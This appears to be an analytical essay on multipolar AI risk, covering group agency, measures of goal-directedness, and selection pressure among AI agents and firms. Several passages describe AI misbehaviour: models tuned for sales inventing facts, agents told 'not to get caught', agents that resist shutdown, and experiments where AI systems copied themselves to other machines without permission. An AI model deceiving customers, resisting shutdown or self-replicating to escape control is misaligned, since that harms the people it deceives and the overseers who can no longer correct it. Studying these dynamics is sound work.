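In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how an institution made up of nothing but people and rules could have aims of its own. On their account, a group is an agent if it forms consistent judgements and acts on them, so that we can best understand its behaviour by treating it as a single agent. To stay consistent, the group may have to hold a judgement that most of its members reject.

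Suppose three directors of a company have to decide whether to release a new AI product. They vote on three propositions:

| | A rival will release this year | If the rival releases, we should too | We should release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Cleo** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. Ben expects the rival to release but doesn't think the company should follow. Cleo thinks the company should follow if the rival releases, but doesn't expect it to. Her answers are consistent because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. Yet the majority accepts the first two propositions and rejects the third, which follows from them. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*.

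The company could escape the dilemma by voting only on the first two propositions and deducing the third. It would then be committed to the release, although two of the three directors oppose it. If the directors voted only on the release, they would reject it. Their opinions are the same in both cases, and only the procedure differs.

A company can reach a judgement that none of its directors share. Suppose a product must be safe, legal and profitable to be released, and each of three directors doubts that it meets a different one of these requirements. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so a company that votes on them separately will approve a release that all three directors think is a mistake.

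List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no clever voting system can avoid the problem entirely. When propositions are connected in this way, no procedure can meet all four of the following conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent opinions.
- It always gives a complete and consistent set of group judgements.
- It counts all members equally.
- It settles each proposition by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that proposition.

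The group could give up completeness and leave some propositions undecided. With three propositions, requiring a majority of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency. But on a board of three that means unanimity, and our directors would reach no judgement on any of the propositions. List and Pettit prefer to give up the last condition, which lets the group settle one proposition by looking at its judgements on others.

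In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) extend the analysis from yes-or-no questions to quantities. Suppose three managers forecast revenues of 10, 8 and 6, costs of 4, 9 and 5, and therefore profits of 6, −1 and 1. If the company adopts the median forecast for all three quantities, it will expect revenue of 8, costs of 5 and a profit of 1, even though 8 minus 5 is 3. Dietrich and List still find that taking the median performs reasonably well overall. They also note that their analysis is relevant to groups whose members are not human.

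Researchers disagree about whether all this makes a company an agent in its own right. One reason for doubt is that members can vote strategically. If Ben opposes a release and sees that the first two votes will commit the company to it, he can pretend to doubt that the rival will move. The first proposition then fails, and the release no longer follows. When members vote this way, or notice the inconsistency and bargain over which vote to change, we can explain the group's judgement by their preferences and tactics. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that List and Pettit's conditions don't naturally describe how groups form judgements. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account of cooperation that starts from how individuals evolved to coordinate their intentions.

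The conflict view has some difficulty even if these critics are right. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned agent tries to do what H wants. If H is this board, the definition leaves open whether H wants the release. Somebody first has to choose a procedure for turning the directors' votes into a decision, and an agent could faithfully follow that procedure and reach a decision that most of the directors reject. The votes and the procedure together would still determine the outcome, so determination holds, but the outcome wouldn't express what most of them wanted.

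### What is left of human conflict

Two competing companies could each have a board like the one that voted on safety, legality and profit. Their faithful agents could then race to release products that all six directors oppose. It would be odd to call this a conflict among the directors, since they agree about both releases.

A defender of the conflict view could broaden it to say that what agents bring about together reflects the competing aims of their principals, including individuals, companies and states. That may well be true, but it offers less hope than the original version. If the trouble comes from people's quarrels, people can end it by settling them. The six directors have no quarrel with each other to settle, and need instead to change how their companies make decisions.

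Today the directors could probably fix this in an afternoon, since any director who noticed the result could reopen the vote, and a good agent would point out the problem before acting. So group agency alone does not refute the view that such results reduce to conflict among people, as long as the members can still change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that members will keep this power, since an institution that no longer needs their work has less reason to listen to them. Competition might also favour institutions that let people interfere less.

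The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system is aligned or misaligned only relative to particular principals, and always to some degree, so the same system can serve one principal well and another badly. He would therefore question calling an agent "faithful" without saying to whom. He divides principals into *shareholders*, who create, regulate, use or profit from a system, and *stakeholders*, whom it affects.

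Predictive policing is his main example. Its official purpose is to reduce crime, but the software learns from records of past arrests, which are better evidence of where police have been than of where crime occurs. It sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The people who live there have the least access to the system and the least chance of correcting it. Even with perfect data, a police force and a neighbourhood might want different things from the software.

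Distinguishing people from institutions helps clarify the disagreement between Davidson and Kulveit. Davidson thinks that people at the top are unlikely to lose power unless AI is misaligned, while Kulveit thinks they could easily lose it to AI that is aligned in the ordinary sense. A tax agent that serves the state against the wishes of its ministers is aligned with the state and misaligned with the ministers, so both descriptions can be correct. Davidson and Kulveit would still have a factual disagreement about whether the ministers could get the agent to serve them instead.

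But if everyone an agent affects counts as its principal, as in LaCroix's broad use of the word, hardly any agent is faithful to all of its principals, and we can no longer ask what would happen if every agent were. It is clearer to reserve the word for those an agent acts for, and to say separately who else it affects.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, which calls for independent audits, public consultation and ways for affected people to challenge a system's use. Some philosophers hope that people who disagree about values could at least agree on a fair procedure for choosing an AI system's goals. LaCroix thinks such a procedure would help but wouldn't be enough. The chosen goals might still be poor stand-ins for what people meant, and outsiders might be unable to check what the system was doing. People with more money, expertise or information would also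 have more influence over the procedure.

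## When a collective outcome counts as goal-like

On the autonomy view, some collective outcomes are goal-like in that they come about from different starting points and return after a disturbance. The view needs "goal-like" to mean more than this without requiring a mind. A ball in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from wherever someone releases it, and rolls back after a push. If "goal-like" meant only this, the autonomy view would claim only that some outcomes are stable, which nobody disputes. Requiring a mind would rule out the Production Web, which has no mind of its own beyond its companies' boards and software.

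### From a ball in a bowl to a robot

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimizing system* as one that moves toward a small set of outcomes from a much wider set of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A satellite doesn't qualify, because after a nudge it simply follows a new orbit. For Flint this is a matter of degree. A system is more robust if it can overcome more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. Four points on that scale are useful here:

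| | Example | What it can overcome | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resting point** | A ball in a bowl | A push | A barrier in its path |
| **Regulated state** | A room with a thermostat | Cold weather, an open window | A heater that someone has rewired to cool |
| **Rerouting process** | A growing tree | The loss of branches, or even of the trunk | Lasting lack of water or light |
| **Goal-holding agent** | A robot with orders to get a ball to the bottom of a valley | Barriers of many kinds | Damage to its program |

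A thermostat, unlike a ball, measures how far the room is from the set temperature and responds to the gap, but it has only one way to respond. A tree that loses one route to full size can take another, for instance by sprouting a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base. Flint points out that no part of the tree directs this.

The robot does have such a part. Someone could change a few entries in its memory and it would take the ball somewhere else just as reliably. Flint calls this *retargetability*. To make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the genes in all of its cells at once. The robot is more fragile than the tree in some respects, since one cut wire may disable it. So a system further down the table isn't tougher in every way.

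### A traffic jam, a price, an arms race and a corporation

An outcome can survive the replacement of every participant without being goal-like in any interesting sense. Suppose one driver on a crowded motorway brakes, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and soon a line of cars is standing still. Cars leave at the front while others arrive at the back, so after a few minutes the jam may consist of entirely different cars. It persists whichever drivers are in it, as a robust agent-agnostic process should. But it is only a pattern that dense traffic settles into. When traffic thins out, the jam dissolves, and nothing about the jam draws in more cars to keep it going.

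The price of bread is a regulated state. Bakers who charge too much are left with unsold loaves and lower the price, while those who charge too little sell out by noon and raise it. The unsold loaves act as the thermometer, although nobody sets the level to which the price returns, which shifts with costs and tastes. Some prices behave more like the tree. When a government caps rents, some landlords ask new tenants for a large payment for the keys, so the real cost of a flat gradually rises again and the regulated state becomes a rerouting process.

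An arms race is more clearly like the tree. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the main powers' battleships, and their navies began competing in heavy cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. An arms race has no final state to reach, but Flint's definition allows for this. Someone working to get rich has no final bank balance in mind either, but will overcome many obstacles to increase it. The governments, not the race, found the way around the treaty's limits, so calling the race a rerouting process describes how the outcome behaves but leaves open whose wants explain it.

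A corporation is an agent with goals. It has targets and budgets, its board can replace them by a vote, and thousands of employees will then work toward the new ones. List and Pettit showed that its decision rules can even commit it to aims that most of its directors reject. Companies often ignore their official missions, but the goals they follow instead are probably those in the bonus scheme, which the board can also rewrite. The example still does little to support the autonomy view, because a corporation is itself a principal, and the broader version of the conflict view already counts its aims among the competing wills.

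### Testing for a goal

These placings rely on judgement, and researchers have tried to find a stricter test. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which holds that we can justifiably ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program predicts its moves better by assuming that it is trying to win than by trying to follow its calculations. Ascribing a goal to a ball in a bowl doesn't help, because we can already predict its motion from gravity. Applying the stance requires a record of what the system did and a rival prediction that doesn't refer to goals.

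A record can mislead, however, so *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as an agent trying to stop it would, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

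They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ground is icy, so the mouse slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it heads left, 30 percent. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese and can learn about the change will switch direction.

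Further experiments can separate ends from means. A mouse that slipped three times out of four would do better to aim away from the cheese, so it also has to adapt to the ice. If its final position stops affecting whether it gets cheese, and it then ignores changes in the ice, that position was only a means to getting cheese.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues think that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that created it.

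The method requires experiments in which researchers change how one variable affects another, let the system learn of the change, and wait for its behaviour to settle. Records alone are not enough. The results also depend on which variables the researchers include. If they leave out the system's actual goal, the method can mistake an intermediate step for it. The method also wrongly attributes all decisions to a single agent when a person and a robot share a goal. This error matters for collective outcomes because a thousand faithful agents whose principals want the same thing could likewise look like one large agent, with no goal beyond the one their principals gave them.

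MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. To measure how far a mouse's behaviour is directed at cheese, they model mice of every level of success, each behaving as randomly as it can while still succeeding that often. They find the model that best predicts the real mouse and calculate how much better it does than a coin toss. If the mouse can see the cheese and goes toward it 80 percent of the time, the best model does the same, and the score is:

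(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

In another of their experiments, an ideal player had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. As the researchers widened the goal from one square to four, the player's score for reaching it fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. Similarly, if almost anything companies did would have led to more automation, the automation that occurred is weak evidence that the economy has a direction.

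To use this measure, researchers also have to be able to run different behaviours in the same environment, so records alone are not enough. That is feasible in a simulated market of AI agents but hardly in a national economy. The score depends on the choice of variables here too. A system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score for being directed at its own actions, so that score is uninformative.

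One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems makes the measure less useful for deciding between the two views. If a system's choices affect a final result only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the final one. So if companies can enrich their owners only by producing things, they will score at least as high for production as for their owners' wealth, even if nobody cares about production for its own sake. Both views would therefore predict a high score for production. The approach in *Discovering Agents* could help in principle. Researchers could cut the link, so that producing more no longer makes anyone richer, and see whether the companies still adapt in order to produce.

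### Ten agents and a hidden number

Other researchers test whether a group is more than a collection of individuals, which is a weaker property than having a goal. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many of them there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 20 too low and all ten agents raise their guesses by 5, it will be 30 too high in the next round. To stop these swings, the agents need to react differently from one another.

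Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a personality, and 200 in which each agent had a personality and was also told to think about what the others might do.

Riedl was looking for *synergy*, information that several sources provide together but not separately. For example, suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about the light, but someone who sees both knows whether it is on. In one test, Riedl measured how well a group's error in one round predicted its error in the next. He subtracted what each agent's guess predicted on its own, then compared the result with the same calculation on shuffled data.

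Only about 3.5 percent of the groups passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. Pooling the groups gave very strong evidence of synergy in all three conditions, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶. A bias-corrected version of the measure was also above zero in each condition, though the evidence was weaker for the agents that thought about one another (p = 0.02). The experiment is therefore evidence about hundreds of groups taken together, and the test could rarely have identified synergy in any particular group.

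With plain instructions or personalities alone, the guesses of three agents together predicted essentially nothing about the group's next error. They did predict it when the agents also had to think about one another, but no better than the guesses of the best two agents. Riedl takes this as a sign that each agent was adjusting to the shared feedback and that they had formed no more complicated arrangement. Synergy did not mean that the agents were working together well. It was associated with success only when their information also overlapped (p = 0.014), and the three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they won. Three other models gave broadly similar results, but the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to escape the swings.

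*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the experiment as a check on the common claim that a team of agents is greater than the sum of its parts. The check is useful, but a team can pass it without having a goal of its own. Riedl gave every agent the same goal, so the experiment could not have revealed a group goal that the members lacked. He also notes that synergy occurs in very simple systems and is not a sign of sophisticated thought. A defender of the conflict view might add that an extra instruction changed how the groups behaved, which suggests that the principals' instructions matter a great deal. However, GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may coordinate quite differently.

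### Critch's control loop and Christiano's objection

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch claims that a process that survives interference probably has a *control loop*, a mechanism that keeps correcting its course. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure, which rewards faster and more powerful ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, including people. This pressure has the same effect whichever jobs the companies automate first. Critch does not claim that these processes are agents. He offers an informal definition for readers who want to think of them that way, but expects it to confuse more than it helps.

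A control loop is enough to make an outcome a regulated state. In different versions of the story, the companies get past the slow banks in different ways, which suggests a rerouting process. Critch's real-world examples include wars, economies and AI companies' race to the bottom on safety standards, in which any company that keeps its standards falls behind. He acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised standards instead, and that its effect may vary by industry.

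Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant is less helpful, because everyone in the group wants to get there. The autonomy view needs an example of a process whose direction the participants did not choose.

Christiano objected that nobody had described such a thing. Competition gives companies a reason to produce, but no reason to value production above everything else. He saw two possibilities if something in the web does value it that much. Someone who wanted production as a means may have delegated to a system that wants it as an end, which is ordinary misalignment. Or a new goal-seeker may have arisen, spread across the companies and distinct from all of them, in which case Critch had not explained what it was like or how it came about.

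This is a strong objection to a hidden agent that holds the goal, but Critch never described one. A system can be directed at something that none of its parts aims at. Kenton and colleagues analyse the *actor-critic*, a common machine learning design with two parts. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each available action will bring, and the actor aims only to choose the action with the highest prediction. Suppose one action brings a reward of 3 and another brings 7. An accurate critic predicts these rewards, so the actor chooses the second action. If the rewards are swapped, the predictions change to match and the actor switches to the first. The pair adapts to get more reward, although neither part aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues consider it accurate to describe the pair as two agents or, in less detail, as one.

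Engineers design actor-critic systems to seek reward, so these systems illustrate what a distributed goal-seeker could be like, but not how one could arise unintended. In an economy, the direction would have to come from another source, perhaps the spread of whichever firms and practices compete best. That direction might be harmless, since even a strong push toward production need not hurt anyone if people still control the proceeds.

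### How goal-like an outcome has to be

In practice, the autonomy view recommends changing the conditions under which agents compete, as well as making each agent faithful. Even a traffic jam can justify such a change, since a lower speed limit further back might clear it when more faithful cars might not. The conflict view can accommodate this because the drivers all want to get home and could agree to the limit. It can also accommodate a regulated state, such as a price. People can move the price with a tax, and it will stay near its new level for as long as they collect the tax.

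The two views begin to recommend different things when a process can reroute, so that people agree to close one route to an outcome and it comes back by another. Settling their original dispute is then not enough. They have to keep extending the agreement or reduce the pressure behind the process. Britain, the United States and Japan extended their naval limits to cruisers in 1930, but in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty system.

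The autonomy view does not require an agent that holds goals, and such an agent might even be easier to deal with. People can bargain with a corporation or get its board to change its targets, whereas an arms race has no board or targets. Critch observes that talking a whole group out of going to a restaurant can be easier than talking one member out of it, but someone still has to reach the whole group at once.

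Rerouting is not enough to establish the autonomy view, though. The naval powers turned to cruisers because each wanted an advantage over the others, as the conflict view would predict. A better case for the autonomy view would be if nearly all the principals sincerely wanted a result to stop and blocked the usual way of producing it, but their faithful agents' dealings brought it back in another way.

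## Selection among agents and the firms that use them

Suppose ten accounting firms in a town use AI agents to prepare tax returns, and every agent does exactly what its firm asks. At seven firms, a person reads each return before it goes out. The other three skip this step and charge a fifth less. Clients can't tell whether anyone has read their returns, so the cheaper firms grow. Two of the seven stop reading returns to keep their clients, and another closes. After a few years, most of the town's returns go out unread, although most of the firms would have preferred to keep reading them. Even if the firms that still read returns agree to continue, a new firm can open and skip the step.

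This process meets the three conditions for selection that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The conditions don't require genes or parents. The first is *variation*, as when some firms read returns and others don't. The second is *retention*, which means that later versions resemble earlier ones, because a firm mostly does this year what it did last year and imitators copy what they see. The third is *differential fitness*, which means that some variants spread faster than others.

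Several things can vary and spread in this way when people use AI agents:

| What varies | Who copies or enlarges it | What makes it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Developers who build new models from old ones | Use and revenue |
| Prompts and settings | Users who imitate other users | Visibly better results |
| Business practices | Managers who watch their competitors | Profit |
| Firms | Customers and investors | Sales and capital |

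*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) concentrates on the first row. Its units are whole trained models and their lines of descent. A developer may adjust a model for a new purpose, use it to train a successor, or abandon it. If success in deployment makes the first two more likely, the models form an evolving population.

In the accounting example, only practices and firms change. The agents stay as faithful as they were at the start, so making them more faithful wouldn't have kept people reading returns.

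Selection can make a population worse while every member improves. Suppose a careful company has people check 90 percent of its agents' decisions and a hasty company has them check 10 percent. Each runs 100 agents, so people check half of all decisions. Over the next year both companies raise their rate by five percentage points, but only the hasty one grows, to 300 agents. People now check only 35 percent of all decisions, although each company inspected separately would show progress. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, compares effects of this kind to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

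The clients wanted cheap returns and got them, as a defender of the conflict view can point out, and they could have stopped the change by insisting on a human reader. But the firms' own wishes had little effect. Even if nine of the ten firms had loved reading returns, the tenth would have grown. Selection therefore gives the autonomy view the mechanism it needs, because it can produce an outcome regardless of what most of the principals want.

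### Traits that nobody asked for

Breeding pugs for flat faces also gave them trouble breathing, which nobody wanted. Biologists call such traits *correlated* because they change together when selection acts on only one of them.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reproduces this with AI agents. The agents earn money by answering arithmetic problems, and those that go bankrupt leave the market. The experimenters replace each one with a slightly altered copy of a prompt picked at random from the five most profitable agents. In a comparison condition, they pick from the whole population regardless of profit. Under selection, the agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The researchers deliberately chose a setting where such a trait was correlated with what the market rewarded, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur in minimal conditions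 but not how common it is. It also suggests why a market designer might miss such a trait, since the correlation would be harder to foresee in real cases.

Selection can also favour behaviour that serves no individual principal well. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models many copies of one agent that all face the same situation at once, for example whether to send a document or withhold it. Circumstances decide which choice earns a reward, and rewarded copies multiply. The model comes from work by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo in 2011, and a simple case brings out its odd consequence. Suppose sending is right 70 percent of the time, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A line of agents that always sends will die out the first time withholding is right. If a fraction *f* of the copies send each time, the long-run growth rate depends on

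0.7 ln *f* + 0.3 ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* is 0.7. So the line that grows fastest sends 70 percent of the time and withholds 30 percent, apparently at random. Its copies are right in 58 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A principal who simply wanted the best odds would prefer an agent that always sent and was right in 70 percent.

The effect depends on harsh conditions. Developers would probably keep a good agent after seeing it fail once, and if copies faced different circumstances, always sending would also be the best policy for growth. Still, the population in this model moves away from what every principal would choose, even though nobody's wants conflict.

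*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who each pick a model and an attitude for it to take. Users who do badly tend to copy those who do better, though imperfectly, and users occasionally try something at random. The population never settles completely but fluctuates around particular combinations of model and attitude. The researchers present these as the combinations selection pushes toward, but don't predict how long a real population would take to reach them.

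Agents' behaviour can change under pressure without selection. In the simulations of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14 percent of agents' actions when they were competing to survive, even at moderate pressure. When all of them survived but had to compete for mates, the attacks stopped. The agents were responding to their situation with what their underlying model had learned in training, and had not inherited a tendency to attack from earlier winners. A market could likewise turn hostile suddenly, without any selection among agents or firms, and recover when the incentives changed.

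### Models tuned to win customers, votes and likes

The best-known experiment on competitive pressure selects among a model's outputs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. "Moloch", the name of a god to whom parents in the Bible sacrifice their children, is a common nickname for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

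El and Zou had a model write two versions of a text about each product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. Their character descriptions came from a collection that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions and the reasoning that led to them. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated audience had thought of both versions. They instructed the model to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the story, and used GPT-4o to check the results for problems.

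These are the results of the second method on texts about new products, candidates and stories:

| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained self | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, sales** | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Llama, sales** | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Qwen, elections** | 53.0% | Numbers not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
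| **Llama, elections** | 54.9% | Numbers not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Qwen, social media** | 57.5% | Numbers not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Llama, social media** | 52.4% | Numbers not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one post, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article said at least 78. In one sales pitch, it made up a silicone watch case. Populist language in campaign statements also rose from about 27 to 30 percent with Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent with Llama.

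The paper's headline numbers make the tradeoff between sales and honesty look simpler than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent is a relative increase, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more customers, while Llama's posts won more likes and became more accurate by the paper's measure. So success can't simply have required dishonesty. The test for "disinformation" also counts any number missing from the source, even a correct one.

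El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more persuasive. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 18 percent on average and populism by 19 percent. Invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The increases in populism and sales misrepresentation therefore look more reliable than the rest.

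Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 choices. Those choices came from only 38 people, so treating each as independent, as El and Zou do, overstates the statistical certainty. This part of the study tested whether the pitches persuaded people, who couldn't find out later that a watch case wasn't silicone.

Whether the trained models still count as faithful depends on what the seller wants. If the seller really wanted the agent to stay true to the description, the agent now follows that instruction less often. By Christiano's definition, this may be a loss of faithfulness, or only a loss of competence if the model is trying to comply and failing. If the seller cared only about sales and included the instruction for legal reasons, the agent is now more useful to the seller. The seller in the experiment gave two signals of what it wanted, an instruction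 and a training target, and the training target changed the model.

Christiano and Kosoy could reasonably classify the honest seller's case as ordinary misalignment. But it shows why the assumption that every agent is faithful may be hard to maintain while agents compete. If sellers keep retraining on whatever sold best, each round can make the agent slightly less faithful, and a seller who checks only the sales figures won't notice. A seller who reads a sample of the pitches might notice, at least when the problem affects more than one in a hundred. Model providers can also refuse training requests. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train a model on the election task, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

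### The case for strong selection

In his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", the philosopher Nick Bostrom described where he feared such a process could lead. He imagined a future in which people can copy and redesign minds, and those who spend time on art, play or friendship compete with others who do only what pays. In one of his scenarios, people hand over more and more mental functions to efficient standard modules, until society is technologically advanced but nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom concluded that the only lasting protection would be a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government.

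Hendrycks expects a similar process to begin with ordinary companies, which give their agents goals and restrictions, some stricter than others. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may break the law only rarely, but it can do everything the first can and sometimes something more profitable, so it will tend to do better and competitors will copy it. Agents that are hard to switch off will outlast those that are easy to, and agents that merely seem useful may spread as well as those that are. Since developers can produce a new version in days, or let agents modify themselves, many generations could pass before regulators react to the first.

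He expects the most successful agents to be *selfish*, meaning that they spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He says an agent that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly in this sense. This definition can cover even a perfectly faithful agent whose employer asked it to do the work, so selection could favour "selfish" agents without favouring disobedient ones.

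Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing AI's move from programs with readable rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to networks that learn for themselves and that even their makers don't fully understand. This is a fair example of developers giving up something they valued because the alternative worked better. It is weaker evidence about selfishness, since nobody had to become less obedient for it to happen.

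In Critch's example of two cultures, selection acts on practices, because the efficient subculture spreads by imitation. More generally, Critch thought that organisations whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more would tend to beat organisations with other goals, such as people having good relationships with their children.

### Breeders and wild populations

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks draws too much from Lewontin's three conditions. Domestic dogs meet all three and have evolved under selection for thousands of years, yet many breeds have become gentle and obedient. A dog's character depends on who decides which animals reproduce. In the wild, selfishness usually helps animals survive, but a breeder can choose puppies that don't bite. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to release, copy and withdraw,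 and mostly choose helpful ones.

Boudry and Friederich also think that AI develops less like a wild species than Hendrycks suggests, because companies borrow one another's ideas, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers make large deliberate changes rather than relying on small accidental ones. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could develop deadly systems, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

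Competition among companies doesn't have to make products more dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about crashes, regulators investigate them, and an airline can go bankrupt after a disaster. Pan Am did after the Lockerbie bombing exposed failures in its security, partly because of the legal settlements. Boudry and Friederich describe a similar pattern in nuclear power.

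In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make nearly the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. But they aren't reassured, because farmers choose animals for traits like milk or wool that have little effect on whether the farmer stays in charge, while people choose AI systems for intelligence, which might affect whether people stay in charge. And where anyone can download and modify a model, thousands of users, platforms and criminals choose what to select for. A developer may select for obedience, and a platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling.

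Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that breeding done by many separate people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced their crops without a central plan, and differences in people's tastes make it less likely that everything converges on one type. Boudry compares a platform that breeds addictive agents to a tobacco company designing cigarettes, because the harm comes from people who want profit. Boudry adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

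In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even careful breeders can go wrong, because they can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests, and tests may miss a rare disaster. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves onto other machines without permission, which could allow them to escape breeding. Boudry agrees that agents reproducing on their own would be dangerous, and thinks some probably will at some point. He expects a contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt down AI that has escaped.

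Escaped agents have no principals, so that part of the dispute is about a different danger. For faithful agents, domestication is the right comparison, and Boudry and Friederich make a strong case that it need not produce agents that seek power. Their argument is less reassuring about the accounting firms, where no one selecting the agents chose a town full of unread returns and no agent is selfish in the ordinary sense. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce results that none of the companies intended.

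The airline comparison suggests that selection among domesticated agents protects people mainly when those doing the selecting can see the harm and have to bear it. A plane crash is public, harms the airline's own customers, and costs the airline money. An error in an unread tax return may surface years later, if at all. When the harm falls on outsiders, as with a factory's smoke, customers may not select against it at all.

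### What it costs to keep one's values

Selection changes a population more when the winners have a larger advantage. In the 2021 debate, Christiano tried to estimate this advantage for people who do nothing but accumulate wealth. He said that if everyone else saved 99 percent of their income, one person saved 95 percent, and the economy grew 10,000-fold, that person's share of the economy would fall by about half.

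How far the person's share of wealth falls depends on how saving turns into growth. If growth is proportional to saving, the person's wealth grows 95/99 as fast as everyone else's. When everyone else's wealth has multiplied by 10,000, the person's has multiplied by 10,000 to the power 95/99, or about 6,890, so the person's share has fallen to about 0.69 of what it was. If the 95/99 ratio is instead applied once each time the economy doubles, the share falls to about 0.58 of what it was, because growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings and 95/99 to the power 13.3 is about 0.58. Either way, the loss is somewhat smaller than Christiano said, which helps his argument, and the person becomes thousands of times richer.

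Spending a little on what one cares about is therefore not a great handicap. Christiano thought preserving human values would require only a tiny sacrifice, even over cosmological time, and cited Shulman's work on the question. This is partly because of strategy-stealing, in which patient people can invest as single-mindedly as their rivals and spend the returns later.

Human oversight could cost much more, because it may slow every round of investment. Suppose it reduces a group's growth rate by a fraction *c*. When the rest of the economy has grown by a factor *G*, a small group's share will have been multiplied by *G* to the power −*c*. For 10,000-fold growth, this gives:

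| Reduction in growth rate | Share that remains, as a fraction of the original |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 |
| 4% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.40 |
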